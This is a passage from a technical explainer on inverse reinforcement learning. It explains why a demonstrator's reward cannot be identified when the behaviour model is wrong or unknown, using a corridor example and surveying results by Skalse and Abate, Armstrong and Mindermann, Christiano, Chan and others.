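| Recordings of optimal behaviour | The same, plus a good deal of freedom in states the demonstrator never visits |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
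| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

The result for optimal policies assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. This rules out the zero reward in the corridor, because an indifferent demonstrator would sometimes step left. Ng and Russell's inequalities allow the zero reward because they don't make this assumption, so an indifferent demonstrator could happen to walk right every time.

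Surprisingly, a demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. A *noisily rational* demonstrator takes better actions more often, and the odds between two actions depend on the difference in their returns:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a')]\big)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how rare mistakes are. Suppose such a demonstrator steps right from cell 5 with probability 0.6, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the reward in cell 8 were twice as large, the difference in returns would double and the odds would become $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to 1. An optimal demonstrator would walk straight to cell 8 in both cases. The mistakes therefore show how much the demonstrator cares, but only if the observer already knows $\beta$, since doubling $\beta$ would have the same effect as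 doubling the reward.

The zero reward also no longer fits all behaviour, because it would make a noisily rational demonstrator step left and right equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about maximum-entropy agents, another standard model of noisy choice. The constant-reward example, often used to show that inverse reinforcement learning can never identify the reward, doesn't apply to those agents.

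Noise has the same effect on comparisons. If people are more likely to misrank two trajectories when their returns are close, the frequency of errors shows how far apart the returns are. Error-free rankings give only the order. For example, if someone always ranks tea above water and water above coffee, we can't tell whether they would prefer water for certain to a coin toss between tea and coffee. An agent that faces such gambles needs this information, and Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons don't always determine an optimal policy.

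Rankings are a form of direct specification, so the table offers some support for the view that behaviour alone is the poorer input. In theory, noisy comparisons of arbitrary pieces of behaviour determine every reward that matters, which even unlimited recordings of perfect behaviour do not. But the theory assumes that the observer has an exact formula for people's errors and enough repetitions of every comparison to measure its error rate, which no real dataset provides.

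### What a few recordings leave open

Having only a few recordings can also leave ambiguity that more data could remove. Suppose the goal could be any cell, and the recording ends after two steps, in cell 7. Cells 8, 9 and 10 then fit equally well. A hundred copies of this recording would not narrow down the goal any further, because an optimal demonstrator takes the same two steps towards all three. A longer recording would help, and so would one that started in cell 9, where the first step would distinguish cell 8 from cell 10. The instruction "Go to cell 8" identifies the goal without a demonstration.

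States that the demonstrator never visits are a harder problem. Suppose cell 8 has a trapdoor that ends the episode regardless of the agent's goal. One demonstrator wants to reach cell 8, while another loses 1 each time it steps left. Starting from cell 5, both walk right until they fall through the trapdoor. In cells 9 and 10, the first would turn back and the second would walk into the end wall, but no recording that starts in cell 5 reaches those cells.

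Varying the starting cell would fix this, though perhaps slowly. If one recording in twenty starts in cell 9 or 10, the chance that none of 14 recordings starts there is still about one half ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$). It takes 59 recordings to bring that chance below 5%.

Recordings do partly constrain the rewards of unvisited states. Suppose cell 1 also has a trapdoor with a prize. A demonstrator that starts in cell 5 and walks right has turned that prize down. Since cell 1 is four steps away and cell 8 is three, the prize in cell 1 can be worth at most $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ times the reward in cell 8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited states can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to leave the demonstrator's path.

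### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner will act in the same corridor and start from the same cell. The plain reward for cell 8, the shaped reward and the penalty for stepping left all lead it from cell 5 to cell 8. Skalse and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, recordings of optimal behaviour are enough to compute an optimal policy. This again depends on excluding indifferent demonstrators, because a learner trained on the zero reward could do anything. The ambiguity matters more when the reward is meant to explain a person's motives. Skalse and Abate note that this requires knowing the demonstrator's true intentions, whereas imitation does not.

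Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters too. Potential shaping preserves this ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Other changes to the reward that keep the same actions optimal can reorder the suboptimal policies, so a policy that scores close to the best under the changed reward may still do badly under the original.

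The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose the agent moves by pressing a left or a right button, and somebody swaps the wires so that each button moves it the other way. A learner with the plain reward of 1 for cell 8 works out the new controls and walks to cell 8. With the shaped reward, the result depends on whether it rewards moves between cells or button presses. Nobody could tell which from the old corridor, because each button always produced the same move there.

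If the rewards are for moves, the cancellation still works and the learner still goes to cell 8. If they are for button presses, pressing the right button in cell 7 still gives a reward of 5, but now takes the agent to cell 6. Pressing the left button there gives 1.3 and takes it back to cell 7. An agent that starts in cell 7 gets a return of about 32 by repeating this forever, compared with 2.3 for moving into cell 8, so it never enters cell 8.

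Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can give an action any expected reward. Their proof doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action. But the payments for button presses are rewards of that kind, so limiting rewards to the state and action doesn't make it safe to reuse a learned reward under new dynamics.

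### Watching one person in several tasks

Watching the demonstrator in the rewired corridor would expose the mistake at once, because the demonstrator would walk to cell 8 and ignore the buttons that gave reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how quickly a learner can narrow down a person's reward by watching them in a series of tasks. In their setting, the person has a fixed private reward $\theta$, such as consideration for other drivers. Each task adds a known reward $R_t$, such as points for parallel parking, and the person acts optimally for the sum of the two.

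No single task can identify $\theta$. Across all possible tasks, two candidates for $\theta$ lead to the same optimal behaviour only if they differ by a constant. Amin and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state, which rules out potential shaping. Their tasks also never end, so adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal behaviour. In the corridor, which ends at the goal, an extra 1 for every step before the goal would reward the agent for avoiding it.

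If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ by binary search. It builds an environment in which every state offers two actions, staying or moving to a reference state whose reward is 0. In state $s$, the person stays if $\theta(s) + R_t(s)$ is above 0 and leaves if it is below. Suppose $\theta(s)$ is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With $R_1(s) = 0$ the person stays, so $\theta(s)$ is at least 0. With $R_2(s) = -0.5$ the person leaves, so $\theta(s)$ is at most 0.5. With $R_3(s) = -0.25$ the person stays, so $\theta(s)$ is between 0.25 and 0.5.

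Each task halves the range for every state at once, so the number of tasks grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error allowed. Seven tasks bring the error below 0.01, however many states there are. But the person must act optimally in every task, the learner must be free to design the tasks, and a single demonstration must show how often the person ends up in every state, averaged over all starting states. An ordinary recording from this environment shows the person's choice in only one state, so with 1,000 states the seven tasks would take about 7,000 recordings.

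For the case where the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes it makes. The learner proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than $\epsilon$, which counts as a mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all the remaining candidates for $\theta$ and acts as if the one at the centre were true. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of the centre, and the learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. The ellipsoid's dimension $d$ is one less than the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, which is about 4% for $d = 10$, and the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes in total.

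This doesn't guarantee that the learner ever identifies $\theta$. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it learns nothing more about the reward. The variety of tasks matters more than their number. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) similarly shows that when demonstrators choose with a certain kind of noise, their behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

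The binary search also cannot recover from a mistake by the person. If someone with $\theta(s) = 0.3$ leaves by accident in the first task, the learner concludes that $\theta(s)$ is at most 0. Its estimate then stays at or below 0, however many perfect demonstrations follow.

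## What can be inferred when the demonstrator may act badly in unknown ways

In the corridor example, the observer knew how often the demonstrator made mistakes. With an unfamiliar demonstrator, the observer doesn't know this and has to infer both the goal and how poorly the demonstrator pursues it from the same recordings.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer can, in principle, infer a person's reward function without knowing how the person errs. They assumed that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy, $\dot\pi$, so further recordings would add nothing. A *planner* $p$, their name for a behaviour model, turns the reward function $R$ into this policy, $p(R) = \dot\pi$, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both $p$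 and $R$ from $\dot\pi$.

Any reward function at all can be part of the answer. For every $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\dot\pi$, and the two together fit the behaviour perfectly. Bayes' rule doesn't solve this by itself, because the probability of the behaviour under a given reward depends on how probable each planner is:

$$P(\dot\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\dot\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

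An observer can't calculate the left-hand side without assuming something about $P(p)$. Watching the person in more environments narrows down the reward when the planner is known, but it doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because a wrong planner-reward pair can match the behaviour in every environment.

A learner that acts on the wrong reward could lose a lot. *Regret* is the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy. For any policy $\pi$, the regret under a reward $R$ and the regret under the opposite reward $-R$ add up to a fixed amount:

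$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

Here $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under $R$. The right-hand side is the gap between the best and the worst possible return, so any policy the learner chooses loses at least half of that gap under one of the two rewards. The learner cannot avoid this risk while both rewards remain possible.

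### Five explanations of a losing chess player

Suppose a beginner loses most of her chess games, and an observer knows what she would play in every position. At least five explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | With a beginner's mistakes | Play winning moves |
| To play exactly the moves she plays | Perfectly | Play the same moves |
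| To avoid exactly the moves she plays | By always choosing what she likes least | Play any other moves |
| Nothing | By habit | Anything |
| To lose | By pursuing the opposite of what she wants, with a beginner's mistakes | Lose on purpose |

All five predict every move equally well. Most people would pick the first without hesitation and call the others contrived. That suggests using Occam's razor to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

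By this measure, the three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate (the perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser and the player with no preferences) are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any program that outputs a planner and a reward that fit the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to output the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.

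A program for the policy, in turn, needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair. For the perfect maximiser, those lines give a reward of 1 to the policy's own action and 0 to every other action, and then choose the action with the highest immediate reward. If $(p_0, R_0)$ is a degenerate pair and $(p, R)$ is any pair that fits, then

$$K(p_0, R_0) \;\le\; K(\dot\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

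where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra lines. The player who wants to lose costs little more than the player who wants to win, because two minus signs turn one into the other. One reverses the reward, and the other makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives.

The true explanation probably needs a much longer program, because it also has to separate what the demonstrator wants from the mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify the size of every such effect.

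People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who judge a choice rational sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A program that identified mistakes as one particular person does would also have to include that person's judgements.

A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the true pair is 20 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are about a million to one, and more demonstrations don't change those odds because both pairs fit all the data.

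However, Armstrong and Mindermann prove only that the degenerate pairs are nearly the simplest. The claim that the true pair is much more complex is a conjecture, supported by the qualitative evidence above and by the failure of centuries of work on rationality to find a simple rule. The argument depends heavily on this conjecture, because if the true pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs could be up to $c_1 + c_2$ bits longer. If that came to 20 bits, the true pair would have the million-to-one advantage.

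### Attempts to rescue the true explanation

The result depends on a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations like choosing the largest number or adding a minus sign are short. Someone could easily design a language in which the true pair takes a single character and every other pair takes pages, but they would have to know the true pair already.

Another proposal is to count a program's running time as well as its length. This seems to penalise the perfect maximiser, whose program runs the policy again for every action it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the player with no preferences is unaffected, since her program runs the policy only once. The other two degenerate pairs also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then find the policy inside and run it directly.

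Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the zero reward is already the simplest reward and "choose the highest immediate reward" is about the simplest planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the true pair to be simpler than mixtures, such as one in which the player has no preferences in half of all positions and is a perfect maximiser in the rest.

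A more promising idea is to look at how the person decides. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two opposite rewards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand.

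If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would work only if a variable called "chance of winning" really represented that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour again requires assumptions about how she turns wants into actions.

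People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a good decision as well as what people do. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough and the rest could be learned from data.

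Inferring a reward from an instruction also requires a normative assumption, because a person's complete policy includes what they say. Somebody who always asked for the opposite of what they wanted would say "Go to cell 8" when they wanted cell 2. Basing a reward model on the literal instruction therefore relies on the speaker being sincere and competent. That assumption is modest and usually correct, whereas it is much harder to model correctly all the ways in which a stranger might walk badly.

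### Predicting people perfectly isn't enough

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay in the same Alignment Forum sequence as the one by Steinhardt and Evans. In his "easy" problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open and thinks it would be very hard even for simple decisions in a toy world.

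He starts from the fact that machine learning usually rewards accurate prediction. A perfectly accurate model of a person can imitate that person but can't do better. Doing better requires a model of the person's mistakes, which determines what to throw out and what to keep. As he puts it, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Accurate prediction doesn't show which error model is right, since all five explanations of the chess player predict her moves equally well.

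In the corridor, a perfect copy of the demonstrator is just as slow as the demonstrator. To walk straight to cell 8, a machine must treat the steps to the left as mistakes, but how accurately it predicts steps doesn't show whether the left steps or the right ones are the mistakes.

Christiano allows an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks inference from behaviour can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The simulated robot tasks that Schwarzer and colleagues use are more like driving than designing a city. So Christiano's argument is a stronger objection to inferring everything a person values than to inferring where a robot arm should put an object.

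### Demonstrators who walk to the wrong end

How much the unknown errors matter depends on their kind. Suppose that a share $q$ of demonstrators head for their goal, while the rest head for its mirror image, so that someone whose goal is cell 8 heads for cell 2. Both kinds step towards wherever they are heading with probability 0.6. The ten-step recording is 2.25 times as likely from someone heading for cell 8 as from someone heading for cell 2. With equal prior odds, the probability that the goal is cell 8 is therefore

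$$P(\text{goal } 8) = \frac{2.25q + (1 - q)}{3.25}$$

The last column of the table gives the probability after three recordings with the same mix of steps. The recordings come from three demonstrators who have the same goal, but each demonstrator has their own chance of heading the wrong way.

| Share $q$ who head for their goal | After one recording | After three recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
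| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Demonstrators who always head the wrong way are as informative as those who always head the right way, provided the observer knows which they are, because the observer can reverse the conclusion. Similarly, demonstrators who head the right way 10% of the time are as informative as those who do so 90% of the time, if the observer knows the rate.

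At $q = 0.5$ the recordings contain no information about the goal, however many demonstrators are recorded. When $q$ is close to 0.5, they contain some information, but the observer needs many walks to infer the goal with confidence. Suppose the observer sees complete walks without missteps. At $q = 0.9$, two more walks to one end than to the other are enough for 95% confidence. At $q = 0.51$, the difference must be 74, and the expected difference reaches 74 only after 3,700 walks.

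Many recordings of a single demonstrator are less useful than the same number from different people. They show where that demonstrator is heading, but not whether that is the wrong way. When $q = 0.9$, the observer can never be more than 90% sure of the task from these recordings alone.

This assumes that the observer knows $q$. Suppose instead that $q$ is unknown and 90 out of 100 complete walks end in cell 8. The goal could be cell 8, with nine in ten demonstrators heading for it, or cell 2, with nine in ten heading the wrong way. As with the chess player who wants to lose, both explanations predict the same recordings, however many there are.

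The observer can break the tie by assuming only that most demonstrators head for their goal. The answer is then cell 8, and the recordings show that $q$ is about 0.9. This is the kind of minimal normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for. Schwarzer and colleagues don't need to make it by hand, because their training tasks come with known rewards and so reveal which way demonstrators tend to err. But no assumption or measurement of $q$ would help if half of the demonstrators headed the wrong way and nothing in their walk distinguished them from the rest.

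### What a wrong behaviour model costs

Researchers usually assume a behaviour model and hope that a roughly correct model gives a roughly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when the observer has unlimited data. They asked whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

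| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong error rate ($\beta$) |
| Maximum causal entropy (maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

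The optimal model is fragile because it assumes that every action taken is optimal. If a demonstrator whose goal is cell 8 sometimes steps left, an observer using this model concludes that left and right are equally good. The noisily rational model tolerates much more error, and gets the optimal policy right for any demonstrator who chooses well more often than it errs in each state. It fails for a demonstrator who steps the wrong way with probability 0.6.

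With little data, an error can make the observer overconfident even if it would be harmless with unlimited data. Suppose the observer believes that the demonstrator steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. Unlimited data would still lead the observer to the right cell, but the ten-step recording gives it odds of $9^2 = 81$ to 1 for cell 8, a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.69.

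Observers must also assume a discount factor, often with little to go on, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong one. For example, suppose someone can take 5 now, or take 900 now and pay back 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.89, the loan is worth $900 - 0.89 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, so the person takes it. An observer who assumes 0.90 values the loan at 0 and concludes that someone who cared only about these amounts would have taken the 5. The observer then rules out the true reward and has to infer another motive, such as a liking for debt.

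*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor isn't guaranteed to lead to nearly the same policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For any model that is insensitive to potential shaping, including all three in the table, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the error in the discount factor.

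The same holds for small errors about how the environment works. Suppose a step to the right ends in a ditch one time in 50, but the observer thinks it is one time in 100. The demonstrator steps right, although it could have stayed put for a reward of 0. Under the observer's estimate, this choice could be explained by a reward of 1 for a safe step and −80 for the ditch, because the average is $0.99 - 0.80 = 0.19$. At the true rate the average is $0.98 - 1.60 = -0.62$, so a learner with this reward would not step right.

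Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A noisily rational demonstrator who hardly cares where it ends up might step right 50.1% of the time if its goal is cell 8 and 49.9% if its goal is cell 2, so a measurement error of 0.2 percentage points would reverse the conclusion. Ruling out very weak preferences by requiring large rewards doesn't solve this in general, because a large reward can be almost entirely potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

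These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The loan example needs two huge payments that nearly cancel. In the corridor, only the goal cell has a reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which way to walk. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may remove the bad pairs, as long as the restriction keeps the true reward.

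Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they chose those biases to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model, so improving the model tightens the bound on the reward error.

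Skalse and Abate dispute Hong and colleagues' assumptions and their measure of error. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, although many usually fit equally well. Many of their results also require the fit to worsen steeply enough on every side of the best reward, and they leave open whether this is typical. They measure error by the numerical difference between two rewards. On that measure, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same cell are almost identical, although one makes the agent seek the cell and the other makes it stay away. The two teams do agree that small modelling errors can be disastrous, but neither has measured how often this happens with real people.

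### When irrational behaviour is easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of the demonstrator harms reward inference. They simulated the demonstrators because nobody knows a real person's true reward to check the inferred one against. They started with the equation that a rational agent uses to plan and altered one part at a time. For example, shortening the planning horizon gives a short-sighted agent, and inflating the chances of good outcomes gives an optimist. This produced eight types of irrationality, each with an adjustable strength.

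They tested the types in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the type and its strength, every irrational type except the one based on loss aversion, seven of the eight, could reveal more about the reward than a rational agent did. This comparison uses each type's most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse.

A driving simulation shows how a demonstrator's irrationality can make its reward easier to infer. A car has to merge between two others, and its driver has one of four possible rewards. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whichever reward they have. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead also merge, unless they care a great deal about speed, in which case they go off the road to overtake. This is worse driving, but it reveals a preference for speed that is hard to see in drivers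 who plan further ahead.

| Planning horizon | Typical probability the observer gives to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 0.44 |
| 7 steps | 0.25 |

Without watching, the observer would give each of the four possible rewards a probability of 0.25. The probabilities in the table are converted from the average *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward.

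In the random environments, Chan and colleagues also tested an observer who wrongly assumed that each simulated person was noisily rational. This observer's inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. In another of their examples, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

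The mirrored demonstrators have the same effect in the corridor. Suppose only one in ten heads for its goal, and the observer sees the ten-step recording. An observer who ignores the recording has an average log loss of 0.69. One who knows that $q = 0.1$ does slightly better, at 0.65, while one who assumes that every demonstrator heads for its goal does much worse, at 0.90.

The behaviour model didn't have to be exact in these simulations. An observer who knew the type of irrationality but had its strength wrong often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, did better than one who assumed neither. However, Chan and colleagues caution that learning more from an irrational person than from a rational one still requires a precise model. They also suggest training people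 to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, so that the type of error is known in advance, but they did not test this on real people.

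## Assuming a behaviour model, bounding the errors or adding labels

An observer who has no training tasks with known rewards needs another source for the missing information about the demonstrator. The observer can assume a behaviour model, bound how badly each demonstrator performs, or have someone label the recordings. These options differ in what the observer must know beforehand and in how easily the observer would notice a mistake.

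### Noisy actions and noisy paths

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, a version of the noisily rational demonstrator. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, write it as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^{\pi}(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then following the same error-prone policy, whereas the earlier formula used $Q^*$, which assumes perfect behaviour after the current step. For example, someone on a cliff path who expects to stumble later will keep away from the edge now. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, and more than one policy can satisfy it.

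To use the model, the observer needs the transition function, the discount factor, $\beta$ and a list of candidate rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

The maximum-entropy model gives probabilities to whole paths. If nothing in the environment is random, then

$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{Z_R}\exp\Big(\sum_t R(s_t)\Big)$$

where $Z_R$ adds up the same exponential over every possible path. Suppose there are ten routes through a town. Nine pass the station, two pass the park, and the observer records someone on the one route that passes both. If the reward is 1 for passing the station, $Z_R = 9e + 1 \approx 25.5$. If it is 1 for passing the park, $Z_R = 2e + 8 \approx 13.4$. The odds are therefore 1.9 to 1 that the person wanted the park, because most routes pass the station anyway. Without $Z_R$, the two goals would look equally likely.

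A poor fit can lead to bad predictions, for example if the model predicts that 90% of steps will go towards the goal and only 60% do. But good predictions don't confirm the model, as in the example of the losing chess player.

### Hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs

An observer who suspects a particular bias can build it into the model and treat its strength $k$ as another unknown:

$$P(R, k \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(R)\,P(k) \prod_t \pi_{R,k}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

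In hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value. Suppose a person discounts this way with $k = 1$, and that a bun is worth 5 to her and a restaurant meal three steps beyond the bakery is worth 10. Four steps before the bakery, the bun counts for $5/5 = 1$ and the meal for $10/8 = 1.25$, so she books a table. One step before the bakery, the bun counts for $5/2 = 2.5$ and the meal for $10/5 = 2$, so she buys the bun. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, she would compare 5 with $10\gamma^3$ at both points, so she would not change her mind. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting must therefore treat either the booking or the purchase as a mistake.

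The booking is what reveals the bias. An observer who only ever saw her buy buns couldn't tell impatience from a love of buns.

An observer can model false beliefs, as in the example of the closed café, in a similar way. Suppose a drinks machine moved overnight from cell 2 to cell 8, and four people in five haven't heard. Half of all visitors want a drink, and the rest want a walk and are equally likely to go either way. If a visitor sets off to the left, the probability that she wants a drink is $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$. An observer who assumes that everyone has heard would put it at 0. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a 2015 preprint, is an early paper on both problems. In either case, the observer must already know which bias to look for.

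### Planning with limited search

People also make mistakes because they can't think everything through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a demonstrator who plans a little, acts, and plans again. Each time the demonstrator plans, the model randomly draws the number of states the demonstrator considers before stopping. The search favours states that look close to the goal, with some randomness. The demonstrator then follows the partial plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

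In one test environment, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, and each key can be used only once to open a door. An agent with a small search budget may use its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, although it needed two more keys from elsewhere to reach it. The agent can no longer get the gem, but its choice of door still reveals which gem it wanted.

The observer runs this model for many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move the agent makes, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others. It extends a plan only when the recording continues past the plan's end, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal. It occasionally drops unlikely hypotheses and tries new ones, including goals it had dropped earlier.

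Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their limited-search model's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten trajectories, six of them suboptimal or failed. The model's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human guess, against 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer's. In one recording, the agent picks up a key, then turns back for another. The guesses of both the people and the limited-search model switched to the blue gem, but the Boltzmann observer still rated the yellow one more likely, because undoing an earlier step is a fairly ordinary mistake under its noise model. This was a pilot study, and a model can match people's guesses and still be wrong.

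The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a trajectory. The Boltzmann observer in the last column is a benchmark rather than a usable method, because it received the trajectories in advance so that it could concentrate its computation on their states.

| Environment | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
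| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance in the maze because its calculation hadn't converged. It also took 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for limited search. With advance access, the Boltzmann observer beat limited search in every row, so by this stage of a trajectory the advantage of limited search is mainly that it needs less computation. However, limited search identifies goals earlier in the maze, with 74% correct after a quarter of the trajectory, compared with 44% for the benchmark.

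The model also worked on trajectories from five volunteers, ranking the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% with the blocks. But accuracy with the blocks fell from 87% to 43% when the simulated demonstrators estimated distance to the goal by a cruder rule than the observer assumed. The method also needs a list of possible goals and an exact symbolic description of the environment, which isn't readily available for a kitchen.

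### Demonstrators who are still learning

In all these models, the demonstrator's policy stays the same from one recording to the next. Giles and Chan instead simulate demonstrators who estimate the value of each action from experience and update the estimates after every trajectory. The observer updates a copy of the demonstrator for each candidate reward and checks which copy would have behaved as the demonstrator did.

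Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each dispenses an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't infer her tastes from her choices. A beginner wrongly believes that it matters which button she presses. After one button gives her an apple, she is more likely to press it again if she likes apples, so her choices are evidence of her tastes.

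In a small grid with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about the reward than Boltzmann demonstrators when choices were very noisy, and less when choices were more careful. After 181 trajectories, an observer who mistook a learner for a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator, or the reverse, assigned the true reward a probability barely above the chance level of 4%. Inference was worst from the earliest trajectories, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts. Observers who knew that the demonstrator was learning usually did well even with the wrong settings for the learning rule.

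### Declaring a limit on each demonstrator's errors

Kim and colleagues do without a behaviour model. Somebody declares, for each demonstrator $k$, the largest amount $\epsilon_k$ by which it falls short of the best possible return. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying these shares by the rewards and adding up gives its return on a fixed scale, written $r \cdot d_k$. A reward $r$ remains in the set only if, for every demonstrator,

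$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

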